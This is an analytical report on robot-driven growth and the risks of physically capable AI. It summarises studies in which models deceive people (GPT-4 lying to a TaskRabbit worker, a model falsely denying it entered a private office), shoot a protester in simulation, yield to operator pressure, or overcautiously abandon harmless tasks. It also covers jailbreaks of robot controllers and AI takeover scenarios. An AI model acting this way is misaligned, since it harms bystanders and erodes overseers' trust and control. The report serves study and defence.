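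Fuel is a more serious constraint than metal. Binder calculates that building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil. Coal would last much longer, but burning that much would be disastrous for the climate. An economy that ran on solar power, batteries and nuclear plants would take closer to two years than one to double. A reader pointed out that four hours of battery storage is far too little for a reliable solar grid, and Binder agreed that batteries can be expensive. Energy could therefore slow the explosion a lot, but an economy that doubled every three or four years would still grow several times faster than any large economy today.

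Minerals have only a small effect on the estimated growth rate. Binder estimates that as companies turn to poorer ores, extracting copper, nickel, lead and zinc would take two to three times as much capital per tonne. Mining is only about 1% of output, so this lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.77. The estimate covers the first several doublings, and nobody has tested it against a real economy growing at that speed.

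Computer chips are a less settled question. Several readers of Part 1 expected advanced chip production to hold everything else back because its factories are complicated and take years to build. Binder doubts this because chips make up a small part of the capital the economy needs, but he acknowledges that he hasn't studied the industry in detail. Under the weak-link argument, even a small industry can stop a large one if nothing can replace its product.

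Regulation could slow growth more than any shortage. Erdil and Besiroglu consider it a credible reason why explosive growth might not happen, although they think a lasting halt would take worldwide coordination. Binder expects some state or country to allow the robots and grow so rich that others follow. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, an interview with him, presents annual doubling as possible even under heavy regulation. His tables include the costs of the rules that US industries followed in 2017, but not those of new rules aimed at robots. Mines, factories and power lines also need land and permits, so governments can slow them more easily than they can slow software. Competition between countries makes a permanent ban unlikely, but delays of several years seem quite plausible.

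Another common objection is that people wouldn't want that many goods. One reader asked who would buy a car every other day. Binder answers that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is more than three doublings. After that, growth would depend on people wanting things that don't yet exist, or on governments and companies building to compete with each other.

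Demand also affects how to measure growth. Binder counts physical output and doesn't convert it into GDP, because the prices of manufactured goods would collapse. Suppose people spend half their income on services they want only from other people, such as childcare or live music, and $\sigma$ is 0.5. By the same formula as before, unlimited manufactured goods would only double GDP. So Jones could be right that GDP grows slowly while Binder is right that the number of factories doubles every year or two.

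All of Binder's results depend on full automation of physical production. He argues that an AI system able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, since remote work includes real-time control and spatial reasoning. The robot skills of GPT-6 Astra and its successor give this some support, but the successor's failures with laundry show how far object handling can lag behind. AI may master remote work years before it masters physical work, and during those years the ceiling described above would limit the economy.

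### Measurements that would separate slow from fast takeoff

GDP growth is a poor early test because cognitive AI could raise it to 15% for a few years before hitting the ceiling, while a still-small robot workforce could double every year with almost no effect on GDP. The measurements below distinguish between these two cases more directly.

| Measurement | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
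| Human hours needed per new robot, including suppliers | Fall, then level off | Keep falling towards zero |
| Robot-hours needed per new robot, including suppliers | Near or above 15,000 in the example | 6,000 or fewer, and falling |
| Useful hours per robot per year, after breakdowns and human help | Stay well below 6,000 | Approach round-the-clock work |
| Share of robots working in construction, mining, energy and machine-building | Stays small | Rises quickly |
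| Growth of electricity generation | A few per cent a year | About 15 to 19% a year |
| Pay for physical work compared with office work | Keeps rising | Rises, then falls as robots take over |

Human hours per robot are the most informative measure, because they show whether human labor could still limit robot production, the process that matters most for growth. A robot industry could cut these hours by 95% and still stop accelerating when it ran out of people to do the remaining work. The monitor should therefore track which tasks people still do, in the mines and gear factories as well as on the final assembly line.

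Wages are the best evidence about $r$. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, by 2030 wages outside cognitive jobs are 34% higher than they would be without AI, while cognitive wages are 11.5% lower. Such a gap would suggest that physical work had become the bottleneck. If builders' and mechanics' pay later began to fall while output kept rising, robots would probably be replacing them.

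Electricity is easier to track because governments already publish the figures. The range in the table corresponds to doubling in four to five years, as in Binder's transition. But data centres also use electricity, so the monitor would have to separate their demand from that of factories and mines.

Data on robot-hours would take the most work to collect. The US Census Bureau runs the survey behind Binder's tables every five years, and the latest detailed tables cover 2017. In Binder's faster cases, the economy could double several times between two surveys. A yearly survey of the hours worked by people and robots at robot makers and their main suppliers would be much smaller, and would show far sooner whether robots had begun to reproduce their own workforce.

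## Why physical ability matters for AI risk

Robots can cause more kinds of damage as they become able to do more kinds of work. Physical ability could make AI more dangerous through accidents, deliberate misuse and weapons, and by ending AI systems' dependence on people. These risks rest on different assumptions, and a robot too clumsy to pose one may be capable enough to pose another.

| Route | What has to be true | Skill that matters most |
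|---|---|---|
| Accidents | Robots work near people, some errors cause injury, and no other safeguard stops them | Reliability and understanding the scene |
| Misuse | Someone who wants to do harm can control a robot, and it adds to what they could do alone | Doing unfamiliar tasks on request |
| Weapons | Machines replace soldiers or operators, and the advantage changes what governments or factions do | Navigation in combat, repair and supply behind it |
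| Independence from people | AI systems have goals that conflict with people's, and robots can run power, chip and supply chains | Maintenance, construction and manufacturing |

### Accidents

Ordinary robots already kill people occasionally. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, counted 41 deaths in 26 years. Most involved fixed machines, and many victims were doing maintenance. The number is low partly because factories keep people away from moving robots, which a household cannot do.

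*What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) points out that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended in 99% of them still makes 100 mistakes a day. Most of those mistakes would be harmless. But if one mistake in 10,000 injured someone, a single robot would cause an injury about every 100 days, and a fleet of 1,000 would cause about ten a day.

Limits on force and speed would prevent many injuries, but not those caused by gentle movements that are dangerous in context, such as handing a small child something sharp. Stricter limits can also make robots less helpful. In *On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force*, Xie, Rice and Correll (2025) tested safeguards on models that generate forceful robot movements. The safeguards reduced helpful contact with people's bodies as well as harmful contact, which is a problem for a care robot that has to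 help someone out of a chair.

This route requires the fewest assumptions, since nobody has to intend harm. Accidents tend to happen one at a time, so companies and regulators can usually learn from them. The exception is a faulty software update that reaches a whole fleet on the same day.

### Misuse

People can use prompts to make a robot's language model cause harm. In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2025), Robey and colleagues used a program that kept rewording harmful requests until the model complied. It succeeded every time on three systems: a self-driving model, a wheeled robot and a four-legged one. GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* attributes such failures to alignment work focusing almost entirely on chatbots.

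Lindahl (2025) describes research in which several language models, without any persuasion, called it acceptable or feasible for a robot to threaten office workers, photograph people in private without consent and steal payment details. The models gave only written answers, which are evidence of poor judgement but not of the ability to carry out a crime. The researchers concluded that a language model should not be the only system controlling a robot in a sensitive setting.

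This route matters only to the extent that a robot lets someone do more harm than they could without it. Robots let an attacker act from a distance, anonymously and with many machines at once. A cheap drone flown by hand already provides distance and anonymity, and today's robot arms are slow and clumsy. Robots with skilled hands would help more with crimes that require practical expertise. For example, developers currently test whether a model's advice would help someone make a biological weapon, but a robot that could do laboratory work would also reduce the attacker's need for training.

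### Weapons and military advantage

The US Defense Department defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Simple versions exist. In 2021, a UN panel of experts described drones in Libya that their users had programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, although the panel did not establish that the drones had killed anyone.

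Partial autonomy is already valuable in war. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (Bondar, 2025) reports that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army needs about a fifth as many drones per hit. The figures come from wartime use rather than controlled trials, so the true gain could be quite different.

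None of this takes dexterity, because a drone flies through open air and touches its target only once. Tests with cups and laundry are therefore almost no guide to what it can do. Drones are also already here in large numbers, with about a thousand produced for every humanoid robot in 2025. Dexterity would matter more behind the front, where people still load, repair and manufacture weapons. A country whose robots could do that work, and build more robots, could support much larger forces than its population allows.

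*AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler et al., 2024) predicts that governments will start wars more readily if autonomous weapons mean fewer of their own soldiers would die. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on their fellow citizens, and *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a leader whose robots obeyed without question would no longer face that check.

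The roboticist Ronald Arkin has made the opposing case that a machine might follow the laws of war better than a soldier because it need not act out of fear or revenge. He could be right about a single engagement even if autonomous weapons make wars and coups more likely. US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves a lot of room for interpretation.

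### Whether AI systems would still need people

People make the chips that AI systems run on, maintain the buildings that house them, and supply their electricity. Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon (2025), in the RAND report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, conclude that an AI system would need four things to cause human extinction: extinction as an objective, access to key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people, and the ability to keep operating without human maintainers. Capable robots could provide the last of these.

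The argument that robots would therefore make AI more dangerous has five steps:

1. Some AI systems come to pursue goals that conflict with people's.
2. Those systems have to keep running to achieve their goals.
3. While people run the power and chip supply, destroying or alienating them would stop the systems from running.
4. Capable robots could take over that work.
5. Such systems would then have one less reason to avoid harming people.

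The first step is the most disputed, but it has little to do with robots. Critics of the focus on robots dispute the third step. Karnofsky (2022) argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI systems without bodies could earn or steal money and recruit human allies by paying, deceiving or threatening them. If so, people's control over the physical world is already a weak constraint on AI.

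In a 2023 safety test, for example, GPT-4 got a worker on the site TaskRabbit to solve a visual puzzle that websites use to block bots, after falsely claiming to have poor eyesight. The testers helped it, and the task took only a minute. Getting a power station's staff to keep it running for years against their own interests would be far harder.

Karnofsky's argument is stronger for gaining power than for surviving without people. Hired workers can quit, talk to the police or die in a disaster that the AI system causes. The scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025) reflects this difference. In its worse ending, AI systems gain control with people's cooperation but kill them only after building a large robot economy.

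A rough calculation suggests that the systems would need about a million energy workers. The International Energy Agency counted about 67 million energy workers worldwide in 2022, and data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, so the estimate takes 1.5% of those workers. This estimate is too high for electricity alone, because the 67 million includes oil and gas workers, but it leaves out everyone who makes chips, mines metals or grows the workers' food.

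Paying or coercing a million people is easier to imagine than controlling the whole world, which supports the critics. But the work is highly specialised. Only one company, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, so a few thousand people could halt production by refusing to work.

An AI system trying to do without people could run on existing chips for years. While training Llama 3 on 16,384 processors, Meta recorded about 200 faults in the processors or their memory in 54 days. At that rate, about 8% would fail each year, and half would still work after eight years. Power plants need fuel and repairs much sooner, so the system would need robots to keep them running before it needed robots to make chips.

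Factories could be making millions of humanoid robots a year by 2030, so the robots' ability may be a bigger obstacle than their number. Robot benchmarks mostly test tasks in kitchens and on tabletops, which give little information about whether those robots could repair a turbine or find a fault in a substation.

People could also lose their importance without any AI system turning against them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. AI and robots would reduce that need. Retired people keep their votes and property without doing paid work, but they live in societies where most other adults are still needed. Their position is therefore only weak evidence that people would keep their votes and property if nobody were needed.

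### Refusal in text and on a robot

A model's answers in a chat are a poor guide to how it behaves when controlling a robot. The best-known evidence is RoboHarm, a test by Robocurve, which is a public benefit corporation according to Y Combinator's *Robocurve*. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the first round, from September 2026, in detail. Three policies controlled a real two-armed robot and received five harmful instructions 20 times each. One instruction was openly violent, although its target was a doll. The others sounded mundane but would have created a fire, electrical or chemical hazard.

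The 300 trials produced 22 explicit safety refusals. Claude Fable 5.1 refused 20 times, always on the doll task, and attempted all its other trials. GPT-6 Astra refused twice and completed 60 of its 100 trials. The third policy, MolmoAct2, completed only six, but it is a vision-language-action model that cannot refuse in words, so its low score reflects clumsiness. The headline figure in *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* (Downing, 2026) is Astra's rate alone.

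*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) compared seven language models on the same five tasks, changing only how each model received the request and responded.

| What the model did | Requests refused for safety |
|---|---|
| Gave a user written instructions | 73% |
| Wrote a plan for a robot it was told it controlled | 84% |
| Wrote a program for a simulated robot | 25% |
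| Chose hand positions in simulation | 19% |
| Chose hand positions in simulation, with a list of the objects | 18% |
| Chose hand positions on a real robot (six models, 612 trials) | 18% |
| Chose joint angles on a real robot (three models, 252 trials) | 41% |

Misperception explains some of the failures. GPT-6 Sol never recognised the doll as a doll. Models refused 69 times before moving in the doll task, and 35 of those refusals were because the doll might have been a real infant.

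But misperception cannot explain the whole drop in refusals. Given the same list of objects, models refused three of the mundane-sounding tasks in 172 of 210 written plans but in none of the simulated robot trials. In the real chemical task, Fable read the warning labels in 21 of 22 trials and went ahead in 18 of those. The models had the relevant facts but often did not connect them to what their movements would do. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes identified the doll correctly and stabbed it, although it had refused every written request to do so.

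It is debatable whether stabbing a doll is wrong, and both Claude models agreed to do it whenever a user asked in text. The test also used only one wording per task, and a language model judged the simulated trials. Records from the September round do not confirm that every appliance was on or that every container held what its label said. RoboHarm is therefore good evidence that refusals often fail to carry over to robots, but weak evidence about how often real users would be harmed.

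### Everyday situations and hidden hazards

RoboHarm's instructions were harmful, but a household robot is more likely to receive a harmless request in a dangerous setting. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic's Fellows programme, tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios, first in written hypotheticals and then with the models controlling a simulated robot. The models were almost always helpful, honest and harmless in text, but in the simulation Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs.

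The researchers attribute much of the decline to models misunderstanding their surroundings. That explanation fits the knife result better than another, in which Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100 runs despite knowing or suspecting that it had. Better cameras would not prevent such false reports. The team designed the scenarios to expose failures, so the rates are not forecasts for real homes.

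*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) reaches a partly different conclusion. This simulated benchmark has eleven laboratory and household tasks in which the instruction is harmless but the scene contains a danger. Alt tested six models on each task in six settings, ranging from a chat question to control of a robot arm, and the information about the danger was available in every setting. The share of unsafe actions rose from 14% in chat to 47% with the simulated arm.

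Nearly all of the increase came from three open-weight models, which anyone can download. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 2% to 80%. The three closed models, including GPT-6 Astra, showed no measurable increase, and both GPT models stayed at or below 10% in every setting. Astra's results here are hard to reconcile with its record on RoboHarm.

The tasks may explain the difference. SayDo gives models laboratory records, standing procedures and a command for speaking to the operator, all of which make it easier to notice a problem and object. Its robot commands are also simpler, such as "pick" and "pour". The simpler commands can't be the whole explanation, because models in RoboHarm refused only 25% of requests when they wrote programs with similar commands. Running Astra on both sets of tasks with the same software would help show whether the tasks explain the difference.

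In 73% of SayDo's unsafe episodes, the model flagged the danger before acting, so most failures were not caused by missing the danger. Operator pressure also contributed. Claude Fable 5.2 followed the original instruction in only 2 of 220 robot episodes but gave in during 54 more after the operator insisted, usually after a simple reassurance. The GPT models never gave in, but they were also overcautious. Astra left 28% of the harmless robot tasks unfinished.

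SayDo has too few tasks to compare individual models with confidence, and it has not been repeated on a real robot. A broader benchmark, RoboRisk, has 92 simulated and 13 physical tasks. *LEASH* (Huang, 2026) reports generally high rates of harm on RoboRisk for six leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

### The armed delivery robot

*We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026) tested what models do when something unexpected interrupts a job. Each model controlled a simulated delivery robot with several tools, including a gun, and received a new camera image at every step. In one scene, a protester blocked the entrance to a warehouse. GPT-5.6 shot the protester in 21 of 30 runs, then carried on with the delivery. In another scene, a man was beating a warehouse worker, and Gemini 4 Neon shot the attacker in 20 of 30 runs. Claude Opus 5.5,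 Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone.

The difference between 21 and 0 in 30 runs is far too large to be luck. But 30 runs without a shooting are still compatible with a true rate of almost 10%, which would be unacceptable in an armed robot.

Misperception is less likely here than in the knife scenario, because the shootings fit what was happening in each scene. But the shootings do not all reflect the same fault. Shooting a protester to deliver a package is plainly wrong, while many legal systems allow force to stop a serious attack on someone else. The set-up is also artificial. Few companies would arm a delivery robot, and a model may treat a simulated gun as part of a game.

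### Safeguards outside the model

Because refusals are unreliable, Popular AI recommends placing controls below the model, such as authorisation checks, motion limits and emergency stops. These work regardless of what the model outputs, but they cannot detect that a slow, gentle movement is bringing a knife to a toddler.

Huang's system, LEASH, adds a second AI model that reviews the task, each action and each step that can't be undone. It reduced harm for all six models Huang tested and largely preserved their success at ordinary tasks. The second model also relies on camera images, so it could make the same mistakes as the first. A robot in a home would need both kinds of control.

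### What the safety frameworks cover

The leading AI companies publish frameworks that name the abilities they consider most dangerous and the safeguards each ability would trigger. These include OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*. Two public documents address similar topics: the *International AI Safety Report*, which summarises the evidence for governments, and the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which helps companies comply with the AI Act.

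| Document | Main dangers covered | Robot ability |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2025) | "Biological and Chemical", "Cybersecurity", "AI Self-improvement" | No category |
| Anthropic (May 2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; AI research and development | No threshold |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | The same weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research and misalignment | No threshold |
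| International AI Safety Report (February 2026) | Malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks | No separate section on robots |
| EU code (July 2025) | The same weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation | On a list of abilities to consider, with no threshold |

Companies revise these frameworks often, so a category missing in 2025 may have appeared since. The EU has come closest to covering robots. Its AI Act mentions "the capacity to control physical systems and interfere with critical infrastructure" among the things that could make a general-purpose model risky. Neither the Act nor the code sets a level of robot ability at which a company must act.

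System cards, the safety reports that companies publish with new models, have mostly followed the frameworks. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 and Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4, both from 2025, report no robot trials. Companies do some testing outside their system cards. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team runs Project Fetch, and for its robotics work Google DeepMind developed the ASIMOV benchmark, which tests whether models recognise physical dangers.

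There is a reasonable case for not tracking robotic abilities. OpenAI tracks an ability only if it could cause severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A household robot that injures one person is far below that level. Even a faulty update that made one robot in 5,000 kill someone would cause 2,000 deaths only in a fleet of ten million, and makers have shipped well under a million humanoids.

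OpenAI also requires that a risk be measurable, and robot ability is hard to measure well. Workplace safety law already covers dangerous machines, as will the EU's new Machinery Regulation, which is due to apply from January 2027. If an AI system could pay people to do physical work, a threshold based on robot ability might be crossed too late to give any warning.

The existing rules work poorly when one company makes the robot and another makes the model. A robot maker can certify an arm's speed and force without knowing which language model a customer will connect to it next year, and the model's developer may not consider the model a robot product. GPT-6 Astra became a robot controller this way within days of its release.

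Anthropic's account of Project Fetch gives another reason to track physical ability. In cybersecurity, Anthropic saw models first help people, then people help the models, and finally the models do most of the work alone. It thinks the same pattern is beginning with robots. If that is right, a company that waits to measure physical ability until robots can cause thousands of deaths will have no earlier measurements for comparison.

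It is too early to set a formal threshold for robot ability because there is no agreed test for it. Developers could still report in every system card how often the model completes a fixed set of robot tasks and how often it attempts harmful ones. To help assess the risk that AI systems stop depending on people, the tasks should include repairs in power stations and factories. A model that could do most of these repairs without help would justify a formal threshold, even if it had never injured anyone.
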